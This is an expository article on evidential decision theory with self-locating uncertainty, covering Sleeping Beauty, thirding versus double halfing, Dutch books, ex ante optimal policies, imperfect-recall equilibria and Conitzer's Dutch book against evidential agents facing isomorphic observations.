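# Evidential decision theory when different observations pose the same decision, and the proposal to identify with everything perfectly correlated with you

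## Choosing by evidence, and not knowing which copy you are

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is a theory of rational choice that ranks an agent's possible acts by how well she should expect things to go on learning that she performs them. Its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), ranks acts by the expected value of their effects. The two rankings agree in most everyday choices, but they differ when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. For example, an agent's choice is evidence about the choices of others who think the way she does. The difficult case for EDT, and the subject here, is the one where those others see something different from what she sees but otherwise face the same decision.

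### Two ways to score an act

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* writes both theories in nearly the same form. Let $S_1, \ldots, S_n$ be the states the world might be in, let $O_i$ be the outcome of act $A$ in state $S_i$, let $U$ measure how much the agent values an outcome, and let $Cr$ be her credence, meaning her degree of belief. Then EDT scores an act by

$$EU_e(A) = \sum_i U(O_i)\, Cr(S_i \mid A)$$

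and CDT scores it by

$$EU_c(A) = \sum_i U(O_i)\, Cr(S_i \,/\!/\, A).$$

The two formulas differ only in the bar. The single bar is ordinary conditional probability, which is how likely $S_i$ becomes when $A$ is added to what the agent believes. The double bar gives her credence that $S_i$ would be the case if she were to do $A$. The textbook separates the two with a historical example. If Germany in fact had nuclear weapons in 1944, something must have stopped Hitler from using them, perhaps sabotage, since he never did. But if Germany had had them, he would probably have used them. The single bar lets a choice count as evidence about anything, including the past and other people's decisions, while the double bar holds fixed whatever the choice does not influence.

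A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy shows how far apart this can push the two theories. Suppose a machine has duplicated a woman down to her last memory, and the two now sit in identical rooms with no contact between them. Each must cooperate or defect, and each cares only about her own payoff:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| She defects | 3 | 1 |

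She is certain that the copy will do whatever she does. Her expected payoff is 2 conditional on cooperating and 1 conditional on defecting, so EDT favours cooperation. For CDT, let $p$ be her credence that the copy cooperates. Her act has no influence on the copy, so $p$ is the same whether she cooperates or defects. Cooperating scores $2p$ and defecting scores $3p + (1 - p) = 2p + 1$. Defecting scores 1 more whatever $p$ is, so CDT favours defection.

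The disagreement can arise even if the copy is imperfect. Suppose she thinks that, whichever way she chooses, the other woman will choose the same way with probability $q$. Under EDT, cooperation is then worth $2q$ and defection $3 - 2q$, so EDT favours cooperation whenever $q$ is above 3/4. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, cite Brams (1975) and Lewis (1979) for the version with twins.

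Defenders of CDT object that cooperating here only indicates that the other player is cooperating too, and does nothing to make her cooperate. Defenders of EDT answer that people who choose this way predictably end up with more. This argument is best known from Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million in a closed box only if she foresaw that the agent would take that box alone and leave a visible thousand behind. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, more than 50 years of debate have produced no consensus. But the puzzle about differing observations arises inside EDT, so one can pursue it without settling that debate.

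### Sleeping Beauty

In the copy dilemma, neither woman knows whether she is the original, but this makes no difference to her choice because the two positions are alike. Not knowing starts to matter when the number of copies depends on something uncertain. The agent then needs self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who, where or when she is.

The standard test case, Sleeping Beauty, comes from the philosopher Adam Elga, and *Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz, 2025) reprints his statement of it from 2000. In the usual telling, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the whole arrangement, but nothing in the room indicates the day. When she wakes, how confident should she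 be that the coin landed heads?

One answer is 1/3. Thirding weights each possible world by the number of moments in it that match one's observation. Heads has probability 1/2 and one awakening, tails has probability 1/2 and two, so the weights stand at 1 to 2. If the researchers ran the experiment a thousand times, Beauty would wake about 1,500 times, and about 500 of those awakenings would follow heads. Cooper and colleagues give the general rule, in which $\#(s)$ is the number of times the situation $s$ occurs:

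$$P(s) = \frac{E[\#(s)]}{\sum_{s'} E[\#(s')]}.$$

For Beauty each of the three possible awakenings has an expected count of 1/2, and so each gets probability 1/3.

The rival answer is 1/2. Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once however the coin landed, so waking rules nothing out. Double halfing makes this reasoning a procedure. One rules out the worlds that do not contain one's observation, keeps the relative odds of the rest, and splits each remaining world's probability evenly among the moments in it that match the observation. Heads keeps its probability of 1/2, and the two tails awakenings get 1/4 each.

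The view is called "double" because Beauty's credence in heads stays at 1/2 if someone then tells her that it is Monday. The procedure rules out neither world, since both contain a Monday awakening. A halfer who instead updates in the ordinary way, by deleting the Tuesday awakening and rescaling what remains, raises that credence to 2/3.

| Rule | Heads, on waking | Heads, on learning it is Monday |
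| --- | --- | --- |
| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Double halfing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Halfing with ordinary updating | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Much of the literature uses another vocabulary for the same rules, one associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Thirding goes by the name of the self-indication assumption (SIA), because it treats one's own presence as an indication that the world contains many observers in one's position. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) has the agent reason as if she were a random draw from some reference class of observers, or of moments, in her world. What SSA implies depends on the class. If it contains all of Beauty's awakenings, then in the tails world a random draw lands on Monday only half the time, and learning that it is Monday pushes heads up to 2/3. If it contains only the moments that match her present observation exactly, every draw matches, no surviving world gains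 on another, and the result is double halfing. In the discussion that gave rise to the present question, "SSA" always means this smallest class. (To add to the confusion, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, note that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had introduced both rules in 1997 as "consistency" and "z-consistency".)

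Philosophers and physicists still disagree about which answer is right. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) defends 1/3, arguing that being awake at a given moment of the two days is a nontrivial fact and so gives Beauty new information. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends 1/2, partly by pairing that credence with EDT. The pairing matters because how Beauty should bet depends on both her credence and her decision rule, so a bet can't test the credence alone.

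### Plans, and bets that lose for certain

In what follows, an observation is all the information an agent has when choosing that it could use to tell one moment of choice from another. Beauty has the same observation at both tails awakenings. If the researchers hung a calendar in the room, the two observations would differ.

A policy assigns an act, or a probability for each act, to every observation. An agent without memory can only follow a policy, since she must get the same instruction at any two moments that look the same to her. The ex ante optimal policy has the highest expected utility, judged before anything is observed. Cooper and colleagues describe this perspective as asking what the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Such cases can arise without a drug. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of software that runs on many phones at once without contact between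 them. One can treat the running programs as a single agent, though each program has seen things the others have not.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, recounts an example that Christopher Hitchcock devised in 2004 against halfers. On Sunday a bookie sells Beauty a ticket for 15 that pays 30 on tails. Then, at every awakening, he sells her a ticket for 10 that pays 20 on heads. If her credence in heads is 1/2, she considers each ticket exactly fair and would want it at a slightly lower price. If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 on the first ticket and gains 10 on the second, for a net loss of 5. If it lands tails, she gains 15 and then loses 10 twice, which is also a net loss of 5.

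A halfer who follows CDT does buy the second ticket, since she evaluates one purchase at a time. A halfer who follows EDT treats buying now as evidence that she also buys at the other awakening, if there is one. She values buying at $\tfrac12 \cdot 10 - \tfrac12 \cdot 20 = -5$, so she declines. Conitzer credits this reply to Kai Draper and Joel Pust, who built on an earlier point of Frank Arntzenius. On Sunday, the policy of buying at every awakening is also worth −5, and never buying is worth 0, so in this case the evidential halfer's choice matches the best plan. A general proof establishes this match for cases where Beauty's observation is the same each time she wakes.

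EDT combined with thirding fares worse. The thirder already gives tails extra weight for its two awakenings, and EDT then counts both purchases as well. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* describes a game that such an agent accepts despite a guaranteed loss. Abramowitz denies that Beauty should maximise the expected value of her bets, as these arguments assume, and finds that under a betting strategy that is optimal in the long run, the halfer remains open to a Dutch book while the thirder is safe. The question about symmetric observations grew out of the expected-value tradition, in which EDT is naturally paired with double halfing.

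### Two rooms, one offer

Suppose a shop runs a promotion in two booths, one with white walls and one with black. In each booth a clerk offers the visitor the same ticket, which costs 2 and pays 5 if a coin lands heads. A visitor is equally likely to end up in either booth. Swapping the words "white" and "black" throughout the full description of the promotion would give the same description back. The two situations are therefore isomorphic, meaning that the observations differ but the options, chances and payoffs match once the labels are swapped. They would not be isomorphic if the clerk in the black booth charged 3, or if the coin were more likely to land heads for visitors to the black booth.

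The acts may need relabelling too. If a ticket lies on the left in one booth and on the right in the other, the booths still pose the same decision, but "take the left one" in the first booth corresponds to "take the right one" in the second. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* allows for a copy who faces the agent's own decision under different labels.

A visitor can see the colour of the walls, so colour is part of her observation. Both thirding and double halfing then count only white-booth moments as ones she might now be in. But the colour gives her no reason to choose differently. In Sleeping Beauty, the moments Beauty cannot tell apart are exactly the moments at which she chooses alike, so there is no need to ask which of the two facts matters. With two colours, the visitor chooses alike even at moments she can tell apart. Cooper and colleagues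 distinguish exact copies, who have all the same observations as the agent, from decision-theoretic copies, who act as the agent does in all relevant situations.

Suppose Beauty is the visitor. She may pass through one booth or both, she forgets each visit, and all her winnings go into one purse. She finds herself in the white booth and is inclined to accept. From this she can apparently infer a lot about the choice in the black booth. Conitzer compares this to watching Kim be kind to a person standing on her left. It would be absurd to conclude that Kim is kind to people on her left but conclude nothing about people on her right, unless one knew of some relevant difference between the two sides. So Beauty's acceptance is evidence of acceptance in the black booth, and EDT requires her to take that evidence into account. It is much less obvious whether she should also regard the chooser in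 the black booth as herself. She can see that the walls in front of her are not black. But whoever is in the black booth will do just what she does, and it may be incoherent to treat that person as a stranger when working out where she might be, while counting on that person's choice when working out what accepting is worth.

This form of the question comes from decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld's online comment on a post by AI researcher Jessica Taylor, *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. The post concerns agents that choose based only on their current observation. "Cartesian" means that the model clearly separates the agent from its surroundings, and UDT, updateless decision theory, here means working out the ex ante optimal policy and following it. Taylor proved that every such policy is consistent with CDT combined with thirding. Oesterheld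 gave a matching argument for EDT combined with double halfing, but noted that it counted only the dependence between moments with the same observation. Isomorphic situations create further dependence, and the result fails once that is included, as Conitzer's paper had shown by constructing a Dutch book.

In the same comment, Oesterheld suggested a way out, which was roughly to "identify with all objects in the world that are perfectly correlated with you". He referred readers to his blog post *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges* (2017) for details, and said he had arrived at the idea for reasons unrelated to Conitzer's example.

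## Why the evidential rule matches the best plan when copies see the same thing

When the evidential halfer turns down Hitchcock's second ticket, she does what the best plan made on Sunday prescribes, and this agreement does not depend on the numbers. As Conitzer reports, the philosopher R. A. Briggs proved in 2010 that halfers who follow EDT and thirders who follow CDT are both immune to Dutch books, in Sleeping Beauty and in variants of it. The proof tacitly assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes.

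### Counting the awakenings once

Let $Cr(W)$ be Beauty's credence in a world $W$ before the experiment starts, $N(W)$ the number of times she wakes in that world, and $X(W)$ what she gains there by accepting a bet once. The evidential halfer keeps the credence $Cr(W)$ but expects to gain $N(W)X(W)$, since she takes herself to accept at every awakening. The causal thirder counts only the present bet, worth $X(W)$, but her credence in $W$ is proportional to $Cr(W)N(W)$. One of them multiplies the payoff by the number of awakenings and the other multiplies the probability by it. Both therefore accept exactly when

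$$\sum_W Cr(W)\,N(W)\,X(W) > 0.$$

This sum is also the expected gain, as judged on Sunday, from the policy of accepting at every awakening. The causal thirder's estimate is this sum divided by the expected number of awakenings, so it always has the same sign.

Hitchcock's second ticket has $X = 10$ on heads and $X = -10$ on tails. The four possible pairings of a decision theory with a rule for credence value it as follows:

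| Pairing | What each world contributes | Value of accepting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CDT with halfing | $Cr \cdot X$ | 0 |
| CDT with thirding | $Cr \cdot N \cdot X$, rescaled | −10/3 |
| EDT with halfing | $Cr \cdot N \cdot X$ | −5 |
| EDT with thirding | $Cr \cdot N^2 \cdot X$, rescaled | −10 |

In the last row, the number of awakenings is counted twice. This does no harm there because the ticket is bad anyway, but Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, gives a case where it does, which he credits to an anonymous reviewer. Beauty chooses Left or Right at each awakening. Left pays 5 if the coin landed heads and nothing otherwise, and Right pays 2 if it landed tails and nothing otherwise. Before the experiment, always choosing Left is worth $\tfrac12 \cdot 5 = 5/2$ and always choosing Right is worth $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 \cdot 2 = 2$, so Left is better.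 An evidential thirder who has just woken values Left at $\tfrac13 \cdot 5 = 5/3$ and Right at $\tfrac23 \cdot 2 \cdot 2 = 8/3$, and so chooses Right.

The causal halfer makes the opposite error because she never counts the second awakening. If the payoff for Left is 3 instead of 5, she values Left at 3/2 and Right at 1, so she chooses Left. But always choosing Right still has an expected value of 2 in advance, compared with 3/2 for always choosing Left.

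EDT also has to be combined with double halfing to avoid a sure loss. Draper and Pust built a Dutch book in which the bookie tells Beauty that it is Monday before offering the second bet. Suppose that on Sunday she pays 15 for a ticket that pays 30 on tails, and that on Monday the bookie asks 18 for a ticket that pays 30 on heads. A halfer who updates in the ordinary way now has credence 2/3 in heads, values the ticket at 20, and buys it. She has spent 33 and will collect 30 either way. EDT does not prevent this loss, because the Monday offer is made only once and there is no second, correlated purchase to take into account. A double halfer still has credence 1/2 in heads, so she values the ticket at 15 and declines.

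### When the payoffs do not simply add up

The sum above assumes that each awakening contributes separately to Beauty's winnings. Conitzer calls a game additive if this holds and her acts don't affect how often she wakes or what she sees on waking. He proves that a causal thirder maximises her ex ante expected payout in every additive game, even if her observations vary between awakenings. The guarantee fails for an evidential halfer when her choice is evidence about awakenings that look different.

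Outside additive games, causal reasoning can go wrong even when nobody disputes the credences. Conitzer's *Three Awakenings* involves no coin. Beauty wakes on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, with no memory of earlier days, and presses Left or Right each time. She receives 200 if she never presses Right, 300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and 100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she is sure that her other two choices match each other. Pressing Right now then raises her payout from 200 to 300 if both are Left, and from 0 to 100 if both are Right. CDT therefore recommends Right, and since every awakening looks the same, she presses it three times and collects 100. An evidential Beauty compares 200 for Left with 100 for Right and presses Left. Conitzer grants that this may help defenders of EDT, but he concludes that how much an agent earns is a poor guide to whether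 her beliefs were correct.

So the two rules do not always recommend the same act. But if an agent already follows the ex ante optimal policy, neither CDT with thirding nor EDT with double halfing gives her a reason to leave it. This claim is weaker, but it holds much more generally.

### Taylor's theorem for the causal rule

*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* proves the causal half of that claim in a model general enough to cover most of the standard puzzles. The model has a set of states, including a starting state and some that end the game. In each state the agent receives an observation and acts, and her act determines the probabilities of the next state. Utility depends on the final state. Her policy can use only the current observation, and Taylor assumes that the expected number of steps is finite. Representing a problem this way requires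 deciding where the agent is. For example, Newcomb's problem fits if the predictor predicts by running a copy of the agent and the model treats that run as another state in which the agent chooses.

For a policy $\pi$, let $F_\pi(s)$ be the expected number of visits to the state $s$. Let $Q_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected utility of taking act $a$ in $s$ on this one visit and following $\pi$ afterwards. An agent who sees $o$ and uses thirding has credence in each state that shows $o$ in proportion to $F_\pi(s)$. Taylor calls a policy locally optimal if, at every observation $o$, each act to which it gives positive probability maximises

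$$\sum_{s \text{ shows } o} F_\pi(s)\,Q_\pi(s,a).$$

An agent who follows CDT with thirding and expects to follow $\pi$ on every other occasion has no reason to deviate from such a policy.

To see that the ex ante optimal policy must pass this test, change $\pi$ slightly. At observation $o$, move a small probability $\varepsilon$ from act $b$ to act $a$. On each visit to a state $s$ that shows $o$, this changes the expected utility by about $\varepsilon\,[Q_\pi(s,a) - Q_\pi(s,b)]$. Adding up the expected visits gives a total change of about

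$$\varepsilon \sum_{s \text{ shows } o} F_\pi(s)\,[Q_\pi(s,a) - Q_\pi(s,b)].$$

Under the changed policy, the agent may also switch acts on two visits in the same run, but the chance of that is of order $\varepsilon^2$, which is negligible when $\varepsilon$ is small. If $\pi$ fails the test, then the sum is positive for some observation and some pair of acts, so a small enough change improves the policy and $\pi$ was not optimal. The thirding weights follow from the calculation because a small change in a policy takes effect once per visit.

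A commenter pointed out that Piccione and Rubinstein already had this result in the paper that introduced the absent-minded driver problem (discussed below).

### Oesterheld's derivation for the evidential rule

To follow Oesterheld's matching argument for EDT with double halfing, we write $h$ for a complete history of the world, from the first state to the last, and $\#_o(h)$ for the number of moments in $h$ at which the agent sees $o$. The policy $\pi_{o \to a}$ plays $a$ at observation $o$ and agrees with $\pi$ at every other observation. The act $a$ may be randomised, such as a coin flip between two options.

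An agent who has just seen $o$ does not know which history she is in or which moment of it is the present one. EDT has her average over both, on the supposition that she plays $a$:

$$V(a) = \sum_{h} \;\sum_{i \text{ shows } o} P(h, i \mid o, \pi_{o \to a})\; U(h).$$

The index $i$ runs over the moments of $h$ at which she sees $o$. For a history that contains $o$, double halfing gives each matching moment the probability

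$$P(h, i \mid o, \pi_{o \to a}) = \frac{P(h \mid \pi_{o \to a})}{P(o \mid \pi_{o \to a})} \cdot \frac{1}{\#_o(h)}.$$

Here $P(o \mid \pi_{o \to a})$ is the probability of seeing $o$ at least once, and the formula makes sense only if that probability is above zero.

Now put the second line into the first. The utility $U(h)$ belongs to the whole history, so it is the same at each of the matching moments. The inner sum then consists of $\#_o(h)$ identical terms, each carrying a factor of $1/\#_o(h)$, and the count cancels:

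$$V(a) = \frac{1}{P(o \mid \pi_{o \to a})} \sum_{h \text{ with } o} P(h \mid \pi_{o \to a})\; U(h).$$

The fraction in front does not depend on $a$. Until the agent first sees $o$, she follows $\pi$ whatever $a$ is, so $a$ cannot affect whether she sees $o$ at least once. The fraction is therefore the same positive number for every act and does not affect which act is best.

The sum still leaves out the histories in which $o$ never occurs. In those histories the agent never gets to play $a$, so their probabilities and utilities are also the same for every $a$. Putting them back adds a constant, and the best act is the one that maximises

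$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi_{o \to a})\; U(h).$$

This is the ex ante expected utility of the policy $\pi_{o \to a}$. If $\pi$ is the best policy, changing it at a single observation can't raise the expected utility, so following $\pi$ is optimal under EDT with double halfing at every observation the agent might make.

The same calculation fails with thirding because the factor $\#_o(h)$ no longer cancels. Thirding gives each matching moment the full weight of its history instead of a share of it, so the inner sum multiplies that weight by $\#_o(h)$. Each history then counts once for every time the observation occurs in it, which is why the evidential thirder prefers Right.

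This result depends on the definition of $\pi_{o \to a}$. Under that definition, the agent's act at $o$ determines what she does at every other moment when she observes $o$, while her acts at all other observations are held fixed. This is a strange restriction for an evidential theory, because EDT is supposed to take account of whatever an act is evidence for, and the definition stipulates that an act at one observation is no evidence about acts at any other.

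### An objection to the credences

Another commenter on *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* found an error in the first version of the derivation. The formula set the probability of every history without $o$ to zero but did not rescale the rest, so the weights did not add up to 1 and the result was not an expected utility. Oesterheld corrected this, and since the correction only divides by $P(o \mid \pi_{o \to a})$, it does not change the ranking of acts.

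The commenter's larger complaint was about ruling out those histories at all. The commenter thought this was wasted effort at best, and at worst kept agents with different observations from coordinating. The derivation also prevents such coordination by keeping the agent certain that copies with other observations will carry on as before. The commenter suggested dropping both restrictions and expected the result to be close to updateless decision theory. Oesterheld conceded that coordination across observations is not optimal under his rule, but he did not see how EDT could do it well. In some cases, an agent prefers different policies after different observations. He concluded that consistent preferences over whole policies require the ex ante perspective.

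The commenter also asked what was gained by splitting a history's probability among its moments only to add the pieces up again. Oesterheld replied that the split yields a version of EDT with self-locating beliefs, which people traditionally expect a decision theory to have, but that "from a purely mathematical point of view, I think it's nonsense." The algebra supports this, since an uneven split would work just as well, as long as the shares within each history added up to that history's probability. The result therefore gives no support to the even split that double halfing prescribes. It does require that worlds not gain credence from containing more matching moments.

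### Policies that no single change improves

Both results run in one direction only. The best policy passes each test, but other policies can pass too.

In the absent-minded driver problem, a man driving home at night comes to two exits that look alike, and at either one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. Suppose that leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. If he continues with probability $c$ whenever he reaches an exit, his expected utility is

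$$U(c) = (1-c)\cdot 1 + c(1-c)\cdot 0 + c^2 \cdot 2 = 1 - c + 2c^2.$$

The best policy is to continue every time, which is worth 2. But suppose his policy is always to exit. He can then be sure he is at the first exit, since he would never have reached the second. Under CDT, if he continued just this once, he would leave at the second exit, as his policy prescribes, and get 0 instead of 1, so he exits. Under EDT, continuing now means continuing at the second exit too, which is worth 2, so he changes his policy.

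An even worse policy, continuing with probability 1/4, passes the causal test. Under this policy, the driver visits the first exit once and the second exit 1/4 of a time on average. In Taylor's formula, exiting scores $1 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 0 = 1$, and continuing scores $1 \cdot (\tfrac14 \cdot 2) + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 = 1$. He is indifferent, so CDT with thirding gives him no reason to change. Yet this policy is worth only 7/8, the lowest value for any $c$.

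EDT escapes both traps because the driver has only one observation, so the policy $\pi_{o \to a}$ can be any policy. With two observations, EDT can get stuck too. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a player chooses left or right twice, forgetting her first choice before she makes the second. She always knows which decision she is facing. Her payoff is 2 if she goes right both times, 1 if she goes left both times, and 0 if her choices differ. Suppose her policy is to go left both times. Switching to right at either decision, with the other choice held fixed, would lower her payoff from 1 to 0, so neither CDT nor EDT, as the derivation defines it, gives her a reason to switch. This remains true however large the payoff for going right twice, so the loss from getting stuck can be arbitrarily large. She could escape if going right at one decision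 were evidence that she goes right at the other, but the derivation excludes such evidence.

### What it takes to find these policies

Tewolde and colleagues defined the two tests exactly in their 2023 paper. They call a policy an equilibrium if the agent's decision theory and rule for self-locating belief give her no reason to deviate at any observation she might make while following it. They define one kind of equilibrium for CDT with thirding and another for EDT with double halfing. Every ex ante optimal policy is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. They credit this ranking to earlier work by Oesterheld and Conitzer.

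One small game of theirs separates all three. At the first observation, which can occur twice in the same run, the acts are $L$, $C$ and $R$. At the second the acts are $X$ and $Y$. If the letters also stand for the probabilities that the agent gives to the acts, her expected utility is

$$U = 5\,L\,R\,X + R\,Y.$$

| Policy | Expected utility | CDT equilibrium | EDT equilibrium | Ex ante optimal |
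| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $C$, then $X$ | 0 | yes | no | no |
| $R$, then $Y$ | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| $L$ or $R$ with equal chance, then $X$ | 5/4 | yes | yes | yes |

Against $X$, each of the unmixed acts $L$, $C$ and $R$ earns nothing. Only an agent who considers randomising finds the improvement on the first policy, so the derivation has to allow $a$ to be a randomised act.

As in this game, an agent's ex ante utility is always a polynomial in the probabilities that make up her policy. An ex ante optimal policy is a global maximum of this polynomial. A policy is an EDT equilibrium if no change to the probabilities at a single observation would raise ex ante utility. EDT can therefore fail to coordinate across observations, because its equilibria are the Nash equilibria of a team with one player for each observation and a single shared payoff. A CDT equilibrium is a policy from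 which no small permitted change brings a first-order improvement (a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point). The EDT and CDT equilibria coincide if no observation can occur twice in the same run.

The three concepts also differ in how hard they are to compute. Finding an ex ante optimal policy is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method exists unless many other problems that look intractable also have one. Tewolde and colleagues show that this remains true when the agent has only one observation. In that case an EDT equilibrium is an ex ante optimal policy, so finding one is just as hard. CDT equilibria are easier to find. A computer can look for one by gradient ascent, climbing the polynomial in small steps, and the 2024 paper shows that polynomial time is enough to find a moderately precise answer. For EDT equilibria, the paper has a matching result only when the number of acts at each observation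 stays below a fixed bound.

The gap widens with several players. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, proved that every finite game of this kind has a CDT equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues describe a penalty shoot-out between a forgetful striker and a goalkeeper that, for some payoffs, has no EDT equilibrium. They also show that, under standard assumptions, deciding whether a game has an EDT equilibrium is in general harder than NP. They ask whether this makes causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. It may, but an agent who settles for whichever CDT equilibrium is easiest to find can't be sure it is a good one. The driver who continues with probability 1/4, for example, is also at a CDT equilibrium.

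More recent work looks for cases that are tractable in practice. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) identifies new classes of games that can be solved in polynomial time, in all of which the player never faces the same observation twice in one run. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, built the first benchmark set for such decisions and compared several algorithms on 61 instances. Some of the problems model an AI system that cannot tell whether it is in a test or in the real world, and others model a system that must forget private information. The algorithms search for CDT equilibria. The best ones use regret matching, which gives more probability to acts that would have done better in earlier rounds of the search. They often converged orders of magnitude faster than gradient methods and found policies worth at least as much. Gurobi,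 a commercial solver that guarantees a global optimum if it finishes, converged only on tiny instances.

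## How symmetric observations lead an evidential agent into a sure loss

Briggs's proof that an evidential halfer avoids a sure loss applies only if every awakening looks the same to her. Conitzer drops that assumption and gives an example in which Beauty faces the same decision in rooms of different colours. If she follows EDT, she accepts bets that together lose her 2 however the coins land, whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

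### Two coins and three colours

Beauty wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday. On Tuesday she has no memory of Monday, and all she learns on waking is the colour of her room. Two fair coins settle the colours. Coin 1 has a white side and a black side, and Monday's room takes the colour that comes up. Coin 2 has a grey side and a side marked "opposite". If it lands Grey, Tuesday's room is grey. If it lands Opposite, Tuesday's room is black after a white Monday and white after a black Monday. This gives four equally likely worlds, which Conitzer labels by the initials of the two results:

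| World | Monday's room | Tuesday's room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WG | white | grey |
| WO | white | black |
| BO | black | white |
| BG | black | grey |

If Beauty wakes in a white room, she can rule out world BG, which has no white room. Each of the other three worlds has exactly one white awakening. A halfer keeps the relative odds of these worlds, which were equal, and gives each 1/3. A thirder weights each world by its number of white awakenings, and so also gives each 1/3. Coin 2 landed Opposite in two of the three worlds, so both the halfer and the thirder give Opposite a credence of 2/3. If she wakes in a black room, she rules out WG instead, and Opposite again gets 2/3.

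The grey room keeps the old dispute about credences out of the example. In an earlier variant, Michael Titelbaum's Technicolor Beauty (2008), Beauty sleeps through Tuesday if the original coin lands heads, and a second coin decides whether she sees red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday or the other way round. Seeing red leaves one heads world and two tails worlds, so a halfer's credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the colour has nothing to do with the original coin. Briggs counted this against halfing. The philosopher John Pittard objected that halfers need not accept this result. Beauty can restore the 1/2 by treating her awakening as a random draw from all the awakenings in her world. Red is then certain in the heads world, which has only one awakening, and has probability 1/2 in each tails world. In Conitzer's example, every world has two awakenings, so a random draw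 comes up white with probability 1/2 in each of the three remaining worlds, and the answer is still 1/3.

A reference class that contains the white and black awakenings but leaves out the grey ones could still give a different answer. Conitzer finds it hard to justify such a class without mentioning which rooms have bets in them, and hard to accept that credences should depend on that.

### The two bets

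Before the experiment, a bookie offers Beauty bet 1, which costs 20 and pays 42 if coin 2 lands Grey. Each time she wakes in a white or a black room, he offers her bet 2, which costs 24 and pays 33 if coin 2 landed Opposite. He offers nothing in a grey room. Bet 1 therefore gains 22 on Grey and loses 20 on Opposite, while each purchase of bet 2 loses 24 on Grey and gains 9 on Opposite. If she accepts every offer, she loses 2 in every world:

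| | WG | WO | BO | BG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet 1 | 22 | −20 | −20 | 22 |
| Bet 2 on Monday | −24 | 9 | 9 | −24 |
| Bet 2 on Tuesday | no offer | 9 | 9 | no offer |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Causal and evidential agents both accept bet 1, because a 50% chance of 42 is worth 21 and the bet costs 20, but they disagree about bet 2.

Suppose an evidential Beauty is in a white room. The whole arrangement is symmetric between white and black, so she takes her accepting here as strong evidence that she also accepts in a black room. With credence 2/3, coin 2 landed Opposite and the room on the other day is black. In that case she buys twice, paying 48 and collecting 66, for a gain of 18. With credence 1/3, it landed Grey, and she buys once and loses 24. Accepting is therefore worth

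$$\tfrac23 \cdot 18 - \tfrac13 \cdot 24 = 12 - 8 = +4.$$

Declining is worth 0, so she accepts, and she accepts in a black room for the same reason.

A causal Beauty considers only the current purchase. She expects a payout of $\tfrac23 \cdot 33 = 22$ for a cost of 24, so accepting is worth −2 and she declines. Halfers and thirders agree on the 2/3, so she declines whichever she is.

Judged on Sunday, the policy of always accepting bet 2 has equal chances of gaining 18 and losing 24, so its expected value is −3. The best plan is to buy bet 1 and never buy bet 2, which has an expected value of 1. The causal agent follows this plan, but the evidential agent strictly prefers to accept each bet. Hitchcock's halfer, by contrast, was indifferent.

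### What the white room rules out

The ex ante value and the evidential value of bet 2 use the same payoffs, but the second leaves out a world. On Sunday, Beauty averages the results of always accepting over WG, WO, BO and BG in that order. In the white room she averages over the first three:

$$\tfrac14(-24 + 18 + 18 - 24) = -3, \qquad \tfrac13(-24 + 18 + 18) = +4.$$

She is right to drop BG, since she can see that the room is white. But she still counts her purchases in black rooms, and BG is the only world where buying in a black room loses money. The black rooms left in her calculation are in WO and BO, where buying gains 9. Conitzer calls this a biased selection, which makes the bet look better than it is. A causal agent in a white room ignores black rooms, so the bias does not affect her.

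The same calculation shows where Briggs's proof stops working. Let $N_I(W)$ be the number of awakenings in world $W$ at which Beauty has the information $I$ that she has now, and let $X(W)$ be her gain there from one purchase. Let $c(W)$ be whatever she gains in $W$ at awakenings where she has other information. If her present choice tells her nothing about those awakenings, accepting is worth $N_I(W)X(W) + c(W)$ in that world and declining is worth $c(W)$. The $c(W)$ cancels, and she accepts exactly when

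$$\sum_W Cr(W)\, N_I(W)\, X(W) > 0,$$

where the sum runs over the worlds she has not ruled out. This is also the causal thirder's rule. In the white room it gives $\tfrac13(-24 + 9 + 9) = -2$, so she would decline. But if her choice is evidence about the black room, $c(W)$ depends on that choice. In WO and BO it is 9 if she accepts and 0 if she declines, which adds $\tfrac23 \cdot 9 = 6$ to the value of accepting and turns −2 into +4.

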